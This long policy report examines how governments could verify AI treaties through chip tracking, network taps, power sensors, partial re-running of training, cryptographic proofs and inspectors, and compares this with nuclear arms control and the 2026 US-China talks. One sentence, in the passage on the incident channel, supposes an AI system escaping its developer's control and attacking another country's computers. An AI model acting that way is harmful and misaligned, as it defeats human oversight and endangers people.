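A lower threshold affects the other two tasks less. Inspectors at a chip factory record each chip regardless of how many a violation would require, and a monitor attached to a declared chip works the same way in a large cluster as in a small one. Both methods become more expensive as the threshold falls, because more places and people could break the rule, but neither stops working at a particular size.

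If governments reliably tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. This is a reason to start registering chips early, even without a treaty. Each year of delay adds untracked chips and reduces the number a cheater needs.

### Checking what declared chips are doing

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checks: security features inside the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each layer, if fully developed, could verify a rule on large-scale AI by itself. The table draws mainly on their assessments. It separates partial re-running from power sensors, which Baker and colleagues combine, and leaves out national intelligence, which needs no agreement.

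| Method | Evidence it produces | What both sides must trust | Secrets at risk | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records made by the chip | Signed log of what the chip ran | The chip's designer, factory and security features | Model, data and code, if someone breaks the security | Features on sale, probably hackable |
| Network taps | Coded record of data sent over cables | The taps, and the absence of other connections | Little, unless the sampled data leak | Designs |
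| Power sensors | Estimate of how hard chips work and at what | The sensors and the recordings used for comparison | Total capacity and patterns of use | Small laboratory tests |
| Partial re-running | Match between declared work and a repeated sample | A secure computing site | Model, data and code, if that site leaks | Research |
| Inspectors and interviews | Physical checks and staff's answers | Inspectors' skill and staff's honesty | Layout, capacity and what staff know | Usable now, effect uncertain |
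| Whistleblowers | Reports from insiders | That some insiders will speak and can do so safely | Anything they reveal beyond the violation | Usable now, effect uncertain |

Many AI chips already have two features useful for verification. Secure boot makes a chip run only approved system software. Confidential computing uses encryption to hide data from everyone outside the chip while the chip processes it. Together they could let a chip sign a log of its own work, and let inspectors run agreed tests on a model without seeing it. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted this kind of confidential testing with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

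Using chips to verify a treaty would be difficult because American and Chinese officials would both have to trust a chip designed by Nvidia or by Huawei. *Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford group's main report, adds that nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Baker and colleagues also expect that hackers could defeat current security features. A tamper-resistant counter of operations would fit the sample rule perfectly, but it does not exist. Ansari cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

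### Recording the traffic

A network tap copies the data that pass through a cable, so inspectors can use it with existing chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a device that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device turns each message into a short code, or hash, and sends the inspectors only the hashes, while the developer keeps the messages. Later the inspectors choose hashes at random, and the developer has to send the matching messages to a secure facility. Software there checks the messages against the declared work and reports the result without showing anyone the contents.

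The two sides do not have to trust the same processor. The fibre that carries the hashes passes through a simple glass splitter, which lets the developer see everything the inspectors receive and confirm that it contains only correct hashes.

However heavy the traffic is, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record if 0.1 per cent of the records are false, but a 3 per cent chance if 0.001 per cent are.

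The device is meant to stop the results of secret training from leaving the data centre over the network. It would not prevent the training itself, and it also needs guards and cameras to stop people from carrying the results out. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. That is cheap for arms control, but they have published only a design and no test at a working data centre.

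A related idea is to let a data centre run existing models but not train new ones. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets out how strict checks must be to slow secret training substantially, and finds no prototype that meets this standard.

### Listening to the power supply

Training draws power in a different pattern from other work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He gave a program examples of permitted work only, such as answering requests or idling, and had it flag anything different. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one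 false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

These results are impressive for a method that was given no examples of cheating, but they depend on an honest recording of permitted work at the start. Kimpson found that if the operator corrupts that recording, the monitor can miss hidden training and give no sign that anything is wrong. He tested the method on one chip, with a model far smaller than the leading ones. At one false alarm per 8.8 hours, 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. A large training run would set off many monitors at once, so inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, but nobody has tested this on a whole cluster.

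Inspectors can also use power readings to estimate how much computing a site has done, then compare the estimate with the declared total. In a year, 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent of full speed perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations. If the estimate could be wrong by 10 per cent, a run of 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the sample threshold, could go unnoticed. Monthly checks would reduce the amount that could go unnoticed to about 10²⁴ operations a month.

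### Repeating part of the work

Inspectors can test a developer's declaration by repeating part of the training. During training, the developer saves a copy of the model's weights at regular intervals and gives the inspectors a hash of each copy. The inspectors then pick a few intervals at random. For each one, a secure computer loads the weights saved at the start, repeats the training with the declared data, and checks whether the result matches the weights saved at the end.

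As with nuclear safeguards, a small random sample is enough to expose widespread false reporting, so inspectors would have to repeat only a small part of the work.

There are two technical problems. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different runs, so the inspectors have to allow some mismatch, which a cheater might exploit. Baker and colleagues also list as unsolved the problem of detecting code and data designed to pass a partial check. There is also a political problem, because the developer has to put its most valuable secrets into a computer that a rival helps to guard.

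### What a cryptographic proof costs

Mathematical zero-knowledge proofs, which inspired the warhead check, could confirm the declared work without revealing the weights or the data, which would remove the need for that shared computer. The Chinese scholar Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already do this for AI.

Developers can prove how they trained a model, but producing the proof still takes a lot of computation. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving one step of light fine-tuning (adjusting a small part of an existing model) takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proving a single pass of text through a 13-billion-parameter model takes just under 15 minutes. Checking a finished proof takes seconds at most.

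If the thousandfold increase in computation applied to a whole training run, proving a 29-day run on 10,000 chips within another 29 days would take 10 million chips, about half of the world's frontier AI chips. Proving a random one in every thousand steps would take about as much computation as the training did. Proving is also getting faster, at least for running models. Xia and colleagues list a company's result for a 31-billion-parameter model that works out to be about 20 times faster per word fragment than the figure for the 13-billion-parameter model, though on a newer chip.

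Using trusted hardware or repeating part of the work takes less computation than proving that the developer did what it declared, but gives weaker guarantees. Even a perfect proof that took no extra computation would not show that the developer's other chips were idle.

### Inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers

People can provide evidence about all three tasks, and governments could start using it now. Inspectors can count chips, look for cables that bypass the taps and check seals on the equipment. Staff can say what they have been working on. The United Nations brief on verifying frontier AI lists whistleblower protection alongside hardware and software checks, and warns that developers' reports do not replace outside oversight.

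Whistleblowing works better when more people know about the violation. Suppose that each insider has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is then 87 per cent with 200 insiders and 18 per cent with 20. The 1 per cent figure is invented, and the actual chance would be much lower in a country that imprisons people for talking to foreigners. As AI agents take over more research work, a secret project will need fewer people.

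Whistleblowing and interviews pose risks for honest developers too, since an employee who reports a violation may also reveal how a model works. Baker and colleagues therefore want narrow, confidential programmes. They also warn that governments could abuse better lie detectors, though the technology might make interviews more useful.

Combining verification methods helps if they fail for different reasons. If three independent checks each have a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one catches it is 88 per cent. But a government that controls the building, the staff and the power supply might defeat several checks at once, which would make the chance of detection lower.

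### Can anyone verify the sample rule today?

*Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that rules on what data centres compute cannot be verified now, but could be after five years of serious effort. The paper deliberately assumes difficult conditions, in which developers could spread training over many small sites, algorithms would improve quickly, armies and spy agencies would use AI for secret work, and a treaty might cover even that work. It predicts that detailed rules for AI in weapons will remain very difficult to verify.

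The proposed solution centres on a neutral data centre that the rivals build and guard together. Devices at the developer's own site record hashes of everything its chips do. The developer later sends the encrypted originals to the neutral site, where software confirms that they match the hashes, runs the inspectors' secret tests on them and releases only the results. The hashes could come from existing confidential-computing features or from new network devices, which, according to the Oxford report, might take as little as several months to design and install. The five-year estimate also depends on the neutral site, which nobody yet knows how to build securely and which the report presents as a subject for further research.

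Ansari is more pessimistic. He rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most useful for a treaty, such as on-chip counters and proofs of training, are the least mature. He also warns that chip-making may become less concentrated, and the chance to build controls into the hardware could then pass before the controls are ready.

Koopmanschap and Barten, by contrast, treat the monitoring of declared chips as technically solvable now, because inspectors who are still unsure can have the power cut off. Cutting the power would enforce a pause by stopping all training in a data centre, but the sample rule allows declared runs to go ahead. To tell a permitted run from a forbidden one, inspectors need the tools that Ansari considers immature.

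### A draft agreement to stop superintelligence

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that expects AI much smarter than people to cause human extinction unless developers first learn to control it. Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted an agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Several well-known models already exceed the higher limit, including DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

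*Article VII*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, comments on the version of the treaty on the book's website and acknowledges that remote monitoring is not yet secure. Inspectors would probably have to stay on site continuously, or the chips would have to stay off until the technology improves.

Satellites can't find clusters anywhere near as small as the 16-chip limit, so Scher and colleagues would also rely on sales records, police, intelligence agencies and informants. For now, a missed cluster of that size would be harmless by their own standard, because 16 H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed would need about five years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations. Clusters of about 1,000 to 10,000 chips are more dangerous, because they could exceed that limit within a month and satellites would probably miss them.

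If the computation needed for training kept falling by a factor of three each year, then in four years the same 16 chips could do in about 22 days a training run that would take them five years today. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that makes training more efficient. They think inspectors could enforce the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research.

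Baker and colleagues disagree about the long run, because they think preventing any particular capability forever is probably impossible. They would use verification to learn about new dangers early and prepare defences before the capability spreads. They would check only computing work that uses thousands of chips for months, partly to keep inspectors away from small users. They mention limits on chip production, and perhaps on some large experiments, only as a costly way to gain time.

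Baker and colleagues' plan can no longer limit a capability once a small cluster of chips can produce it. MIRI's plan could last longer, but only if governments can verify a ban on ideas, which leave far less physical evidence than chips do.

### Who should inspect?

MIRI's draft puts the United States and China in charge of an executive council and supports each using its own intelligence gathering to check on the other. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, calls for a new international inspectorate instead. The article came out of the Alva Myrdal Centre's April 2026 workshop and uses its data on 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. The parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time in treaties between two states, while international bodies did the inspecting 47 per cent of the time in treaties with more members.

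The data support MIRI's choice for an agreement between two countries. International inspectors are much more common in agreements among many states, but more than half of the mechanisms in those agreements still used some other arrangement. Judging by history, then, the choice is more open than Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest.

The proposed design has three parts. A worldwide network would continuously collect data on electricity, chip exports and the use of cloud computing. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely and others when something looked wrong. Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so that no government would have to make an accusation. The automatic trigger responds to a failure of the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which no member has ever requested a challenge inspection.

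Automatic triggers would need to be very accurate. If they wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts each month, inspectors would face between 1,200 and 3,600 false alarms a year. By comparison, the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year. Electricity data also work worst for small sites, which are the ones satellites miss.

Staffing would be another problem. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate would also have to keep rewriting its procedures, because AI changes substantially every six to 24 months. Chemical weapons inspectors, by contrast, still use rules from 1997.

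### Starting with smaller promises

In November 2026, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by a group of American, Chinese and other researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They take a more modest approach than starting from a ban, and ask how the United States and China could turn shared safety goals into specific claims that each can check. They discuss three methods: oversight, mathematical or technical proof, and checks built into the computing infrastructure. They say that these methods differ in maturity and that finding arrangements both sides accept will take more research and testing.

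Governments have to verify more for some claims than for others. They have to complete all three tasks, including the search for hidden chips, to confirm that nobody has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. If they want to confirm that a company tested a model for biological weapons risks before releasing it, they need to examine only that model and its test records. Baker and colleagues likewise note that governments can skip some checks if they want to verify only a statement about what a developer did.

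Smaller promises also achieve less, because they would not stop a secret project. But they would let American and Chinese engineers try out confidential testing and shared monitoring equipment on models that both sides already know about. The two governments have been exploring an even simpler system for alerting each other to AI incidents that threaten national security, as Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

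## How far do lessons from nuclear weapons carry over to AI?

People who compare AI to nuclear weapons may mean that the two are similar enough for governments to control them in similar ways, or that methods of reasoning about nuclear verification also work for AI. The second claim can be true even if the first is false. For example, the statistics of random sampling are the same for missiles and data centres.

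The first claim has prominent supporters. In 2023 leading AI scientists signed a letter that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI equivalent of the IAEA (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI have also pointed to the IAEA as a model, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*.

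Ankit Panda and the political scientist Christopher LaRoche criticised the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026. They argue in a podcast episode, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026), that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. But Panda and McKeon consider this "otherwise troubled" analogy useful for verification, among other areas. Daley similarly calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic".

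### Five objections to the comparison

**General-purpose use.** Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, call it a "category error" to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and cap. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, and nothing an inspector could see would change. (The article discloses that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument.)

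States banned chemical weapons and accepted inspections even though industrial chemicals, like AI, have many uses. A stronger objection is that restricting AI would block more beneficial uses. A ban on nerve gas barely affects the chemical industry, whereas a cap on large training runs would also block models that people want for medicine or business.

**Private developers.** Governments built the atomic bomb, but companies build most advanced AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February 2026 meeting where more than 60 specialists discussed this difference. They doubted that an agency modelled on the IAEA would suit AI. But private firms also made chemicals and built warships, and governments bound them through national law. Companies can still obstruct an agreement, as the drug industry did when it opposed inspections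 for biological weapons.

A thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, and once a company publishes them, as the Chinese firm DeepSeek does, inspectors cannot get them back. The nearest precedent is biotechnology, because people can also copy DNA sequences, and the ban on biological weapons has no inspectors. Supporters of AI limits reply that inspectors can act earlier, during training. This would work only until training became cheap enough to hide.

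The United States and China have not reached a stable parity in AI. American firms control about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms about 10 per cent, according to an essay in Foreign Affairs. Some nuclear treaties were based on rough parity between the two sides, but others were not. Under the INF Treaty, for example, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

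Dodge and Hochberg think China wants AI arms control because it is behind. Whether an agreement favours the weaker side depends on its terms. A freeze on the number of chips would keep China behind, much as the missile freeze proposed in 1964 would have kept the Soviet Union behind. A cap on the size of each training run would mainly restrict the leader if both countries had enough chips to reach the cap.

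Once a country can destroy its enemy, more warheads add little. The Bulletin notes that the advantages of AI may not level off. If a small lead could grow into lasting dominance, the leader would have little reason to accept limits, or even to tell its rival what it was doing.

Suppose that lasting dominance is worth 100 to the leader, and that an agreement to exchange warnings would spare it a loss of 5 by preventing panicked responses to rumours. The leader should sign if disclosure lowers its chance of dominance by two percentage points, a loss of 2, but refuse if disclosure lowers that chance by ten points, a loss of 10. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and a government that believes a lead can be decisive will assume the higher one.

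| Objection | Earlier technology it applied to | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose use | Industrial chemicals | A ban with inspections |
| Private developers | Chemicals, warships | A ban and limits |
| No parity | Warships in 1922, missiles in 1987 | Unequal limits and unequal cuts |
| Easy copying | Pathogens and DNA sequences | A ban without inspections |
| Possibly decisive lead | The atomic bomb, 1945–49 | Nothing |

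The first three objections therefore show only that limits on AI would be difficult. Copying and the possibility of a decisive lead are more serious objections, because states have never agreed on verified limits for a technology with either feature.

Dodge and Hochberg propose instead that the United States and its allies deny China chips, chip-making tools, software and talent. They cite estimates that the allies' advantage in these areas will take five to ten years to halve. But they also say that computing time is not "amenable to inspections or ceilings", and export controls work only if officials can track where chips go and who uses them. Their examples, such as an alleged scheme in Singapore to disguise the destination of AI servers, show that officials often can't. This weakens the case for denying China chips as well as the case for a treaty.

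### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. A committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had recommended in March that an international authority own or manage every dangerous step in producing nuclear material, from mining uranium to enriching it. The committee did not think inspectors could reliably police nuclear industries that each country ran itself. If the authority alone could legally own an enrichment plant, any national plant would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out its purpose.

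The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations on June 14. He added punishments that no country could veto, and under his plan the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months.

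Each proposal required the other side to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have disarmed before it could check whether anyone else was building a bomb. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan also needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

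Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied this episode for its lessons about AI in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). They found that radical international control of a frightening technology can win broad support, but that this support may be shallow or cynical. Some American officials backed the plan partly because refusing it would make the Soviet Union look bad. Zaidi and Dafoe also think that secrecy probably did harm, and that technical experts were important but needed political skill.

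It is hard to say whether better terms would have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and he may have wanted one whatever Washington offered. The same dispute over who should go first would arise if the leading AI power proposed international control, because its rival would ask what would happen to the models and chips the leader already had.

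WWSG's *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now* points out that almost two decades passed between the 1946 proposal and the main nuclear treaties of the 1960s. It argues that early talks are still worthwhile because officials and experts get to know each other and learn what the other side assumes. This is a reasonable argument, but with AI, governments may not have two decades to benefit from such talks.

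### What does carry over

Methods from nuclear verification are useful for AI mainly because they help negotiators work out what to ask, whether or not AI is a weapon. Negotiators need to know what monitors must observe, who has to reveal it, what else revealing it would expose, and whether a warning would come early enough to matter.

People disagree about what made nuclear agreements possible. The Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit, says they came about "largely because of technology", since rivals could not trust each other's promises until they could check them. It therefore wants engineers to urgently build verification tools for AI. Panda and McKeon think politics was the main obstacle and probably will be again with AI.

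The nuclear record mostly supports Panda and McKeon, since the US Senate did not approve the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty even after seismic monitoring improved. But early technical work helped the treaty's negotiators, so political obstacles are no reason to delay such work.

### Daley's feedback loop

Daley argues that familiar verification problems could make each other worse when governments try to monitor AI. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China keep developing AI, but declare every large training run in advance and let monitors check it. The problems would then form a loop:

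1. To confirm that a country has declared its large runs, monitors need data on its chips, networks and workloads. The same data could reveal military and commercial secrets.
2. The country fears espionage, so it restricts the data.
3. The missing data leave more doubt about whether it is complying.
4. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use this doubt to demand stricter verification.
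5. Stricter verification requires more access, which increases the fear of espionage.

AI could speed up the loop, because better analysis software increases the fear of espionage and more efficient training creates new doubts about the threshold.

Each step in the loop has good historical support. The first three follow from Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security, and the fourth from Gallagher's history of the test ban. Daley's contribution is to connect them. However, he gives no example of the whole loop preventing an agreement, and such a loop does not have to grow without limit.

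Suppose monitors ask for 10 more units of access, and the resulting fear and doubt lead to another demand half as large, and so on. The demands (10, 5, 2.5, ...) add up to 20, so the two sides can still agree if the inspected country can tolerate 20 more units. If each demand is instead 1.2 times the last (10, 12, 14.4, ...), the total grows without limit and no agreement is possible.

The United States reduced its demands for access in both the test ban and INF talks. In the INF talks, it did so after officials considered what Soviet inspectors might see in the United States. Reciprocity can therefore limit these demands, because a government that demands access usually has to grant it too. In AI talks, this might restrain Washington more than Beijing, since American companies have more advanced models and more computing power to expose.

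### Would his remedies break the loop?

Daley says his remedies would slow the loop but not break it. By the arithmetic above, slowing it could be enough if each new demand became smaller than the last.

His main remedy is "filterability", which means that monitoring tools should separate evidence of whether a country is complying from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to check what the tools collected, kept and passed on. According to an article in Lawfare, software has an advantage over human inspectors because all sides can read a program line by line and confirm that it keeps only what it needs. In a demonstration, OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected the code together before running it on private data.

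That demonstration involved willing partners, not rival states with large intelligence services. Daley adds that researchers have recently measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, which does not show that a whole monitoring system would be safe. Filters can't stop a government from combining the permitted answers with satellite images, job advertisements and intercepted messages. Daley's own proposed agreement also requires countries to declare some sensitive information, because a rival can learn from advance notice of a large training run when a new model may be coming.

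His next remedy for the doubts is to have independent teams try to defeat the monitoring system under conditions both sides had agreed on, then publish their conclusions without revealing how to cheat. New demands for access would have to be based on tested evidence. This would help officials who want to know how well the system works, but it probably would not persuade committed opponents. The US National Academies published detailed assessments of test ban monitoring in 2002 and 2012, but the Senate has still not approved the treaty.

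Daley also wants countries to run joint technical tests before governments take firm positions, like those the Group of Scientific Experts ran for the test ban. Since there will not be two decades to do this for AI, he proposes short, repeated exercises, which might at first be unofficial or run by each country separately.

Finally, warnings have to arrive in time. A large training run can take less than a month, so a monthly report might arrive after the developer had finished and copied the model. Daley wants checks during training, a rapid procedure for challenges, and penalties that both sides have agreed on in advance. These measures would make warnings more useful, but checks during training require more access.

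Together, the remedies could plausibly make it easier for governments that already want an agreement to reach one. They would do little if either expected a decisive lead. Daley accepts this, writing that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists".

### Three kinds of agreement

How much verification an AI agreement needs depends on what it requires states to do. A capability limit forbids training above a threshold. Reciprocal warning allows such training but requires a declaration and monitoring. Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines and regular talks, reduce misunderstandings between states without restricting any of them.

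| | Capability limit | Reciprocal warning | Confidence-building |
|---|---|---|---|
| What monitors must show | No run anywhere exceeded the limit | Developers declared every large run in time | Usually nothing |
| Harm from a missed violation | The cheater advances while its rival holds back | The rival is surprised but has kept working | A false or missing message |
| Cold War example | SALT I | Stockholm Document (1986) | Hotline (1963) |
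| United States and China, late 2026 | No agreement | No agreement | Dialogue and incident channel agreed |

The Stockholm Document is a useful precedent for reciprocal warning. In 1986, 35 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed to give 42 days' notice of military exercises in Europe with 13,000 or more troops. They could still hold exercises of any size if they gave enough notice. Each country had to accept up to three inspections a year on its territory. Marshal Akhromeev feared these inspections. However, large troop movements are much easier to detect than an AI training run.

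Reciprocal warning reduces the reward for cheating, but monitors still have to look for hidden data centres, which is the hardest technical task. Suppose a country caught cheating loses 12 units under either agreement. If an undetected run gains it 12 while its rival has stopped, monitors need a 50 per cent chance of detection to deter it. If the run gains only 3 because the rival has kept working, a 20 per cent chance is enough.

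### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

President Trump and President Xi met in May, September and November 2026. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official US and Chinese texts, which are nearly identical. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and says the next exchange will take place "by November 2026". The Chinese text calls them an AI dialogue and says "in November 2026". The word "next" suggests the two sides had already begun talking.

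Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classifies these as confidence-building measures rather than arms control because they restrain neither country and include no verification or enforcement. Schelling and Halperin's broader definition of arms control would include them, as it includes the nuclear hotline. In its separate account of the September meeting, China added that AI "must be kept under human control". In 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had committed more narrowly to keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

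On November 10 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A week after Bessent's speech, officials still had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

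Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI's security risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement, but its phrase "minimum guardrails" is very vague. Just before the meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on AI chip exports to China.

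The promise about military decisions would be very hard to verify, because an officer who carefully weighs a computer's recommendation looks the same from outside as one who approves it without reading it. The difference could matter a great deal in a crisis. A speaker at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting argued that slow human communication can help prevent escalation because it gives governments time to hold back.

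Perry World House's optimism about agreements on AI in nuclear forces is plausible, because both governments have reason to fear an accidental launch and give up little by promising human control. But because they give up so little, the promise is weak evidence of how either would behave under pressure.

The incident channel could be more useful. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and attacked computers in the other country, an early call might keep the victim from mistaking the attack for a deliberate one. But a call only helps if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined one from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

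### Preparing before there is an agreement

Governments often discuss limits only after a technology has become hard to monitor. The United States first tested missiles with several independently aimed warheads in 1968, a year before the SALT talks with the Soviet Union began, and started deploying them in 1970. Before those tests, the two countries could have agreed to ban such testing and monitored compliance from a distance. Afterwards, neither could tell from satellite images how many warheads a missile carried, and SALT I did not limit the number.

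To avoid repeating this with AI, Shaw, Herzog and Potter call on governments, AI companies and security experts to shape the technology together before today's choices limit what is possible later (*Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Arms Control Today, 2026). AI laboratories could practise such "anticipatory arms control" without waiting for a treaty. For example, they could keep training records that nobody can secretly alter, leave room for monitoring equipment in new data centres, and protect model weights well enough for a future limit to be effective.

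These steps are much cheaper to take while a data centre is still being designed. But a company that takes them pays for them itself, while the benefit depends on whether its competitors do the same and whether governments ever reach an agreement. Companies could also use voluntary measures to argue against binding rules. Governments could reduce both problems by requiring the same records from every large developer, and they could start domestically without China's consent.

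## How do arms control research and research training feed into policy?

Arms control scholars have influenced governments when officials adopted their ideas, when experts in rival countries learned from each other, and when scholars took government jobs. It is harder to show that research changed a decision, because governments often had other reasons to do what the scholars recommended.

### The Cambridge community

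In 1960 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences organised two projects on arms control theory around Cambridge, Massachusetts. Schelling and Halperin's definition of arms control came out of this work. The Academy's journal, *Daedalus*, also published a special issue, *Arms Control* (1960), with articles by the strategist Herman Kahn on the hazards of the arms race, Henry Kissinger on limited war and the physicist Edward Teller on openness. The contributors did not share a political programme, and in 1963 Teller testified against the test ban.

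Some of them soon held influential government posts. Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer who wrote the foreword, became President Kennedy's science adviser in January 1961. Kissinger later directed the SALT talks for President Nixon.

In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) calls these people an epistemic community, a network of experts who share beliefs about what causes a problem, how to test claims about it and what governments should do. He describes their influence as a kind of evolution in which the experts produced competing ideas, the American government selected some as the basis for negotiation, and those ideas then spread to the Soviet Union. He argues that theory mattered unusually much because nobody had fought a nuclear war, so leaders had no experience to test it against. His main case is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which reflected the theory that missile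 defences make a first strike more tempting.

Adler found that the arms control community contained factions. One thought that clashing national interests caused conflict, while another thought that weapons themselves caused tension. They could work together because they agreed on what to do next. The reading notes *Adler Emergence of Cooperation* (2008) quote his list of ten ways the community had influence, including persuading Congress and proposing verification methods and conditions for leaving a treaty.

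That last item shows how hard it is to assign credit. In his history of the same treaty, John Maurer credits Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his allies with winning its withdrawal clause. The 1963 test ban already had such a clause, so negotiators in 1972 could have copied it without help from either.

### Would the treaties have happened anyway?

In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the American argument against missile defences and insisted that defending one's own people was harmless. Five years later his government signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited such defences. Adler argues that Soviet policy changed because Soviet experts had learned the American theory. But the US Senate had also approved the first phase of an American system in 1969, which gave Moscow a practical reason to limit a race it might lose.

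Some evidence suggests that the theory reached Moscow before the Senate voted. In July 1967 the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov wrote to the leadership in favour of a joint halt to missile defences, but the leadership refused to let him publish his views. His letter shows that a Soviet scientist accepted the argument, but not that it changed policy.

Cameron (2020) poses a broader challenge in *What History Can Teach*, arguing that the search for stability cannot explain the treaties of the 1960s and early 1970s. Both superpowers wanted to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons, to stop other countries from building them, and to contain growing unrest among their allies and at home. The 1963 test ban, for instance, was part of an unstated bargain in which West Germany stayed non-nuclear and the Soviet Union left West Berlin alone.

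Cameron's best evidence is that after signing, the superpowers kept improving accurate missiles with several warheads, partly to reassure American allies. These missiles make a first strike more feasible, so the superpowers should have limited them if they had mainly wanted stability. In 1985 Schelling himself complained that arms control had "gone off the tracks".

The two accounts are compatible. Fear of a nuclear West Germany explains why Moscow and Washington wanted to negotiate, but only the Cambridge theory explains why they restricted missile defences in particular. So without the research, the superpowers would probably still have made agreements, though perhaps on different terms.

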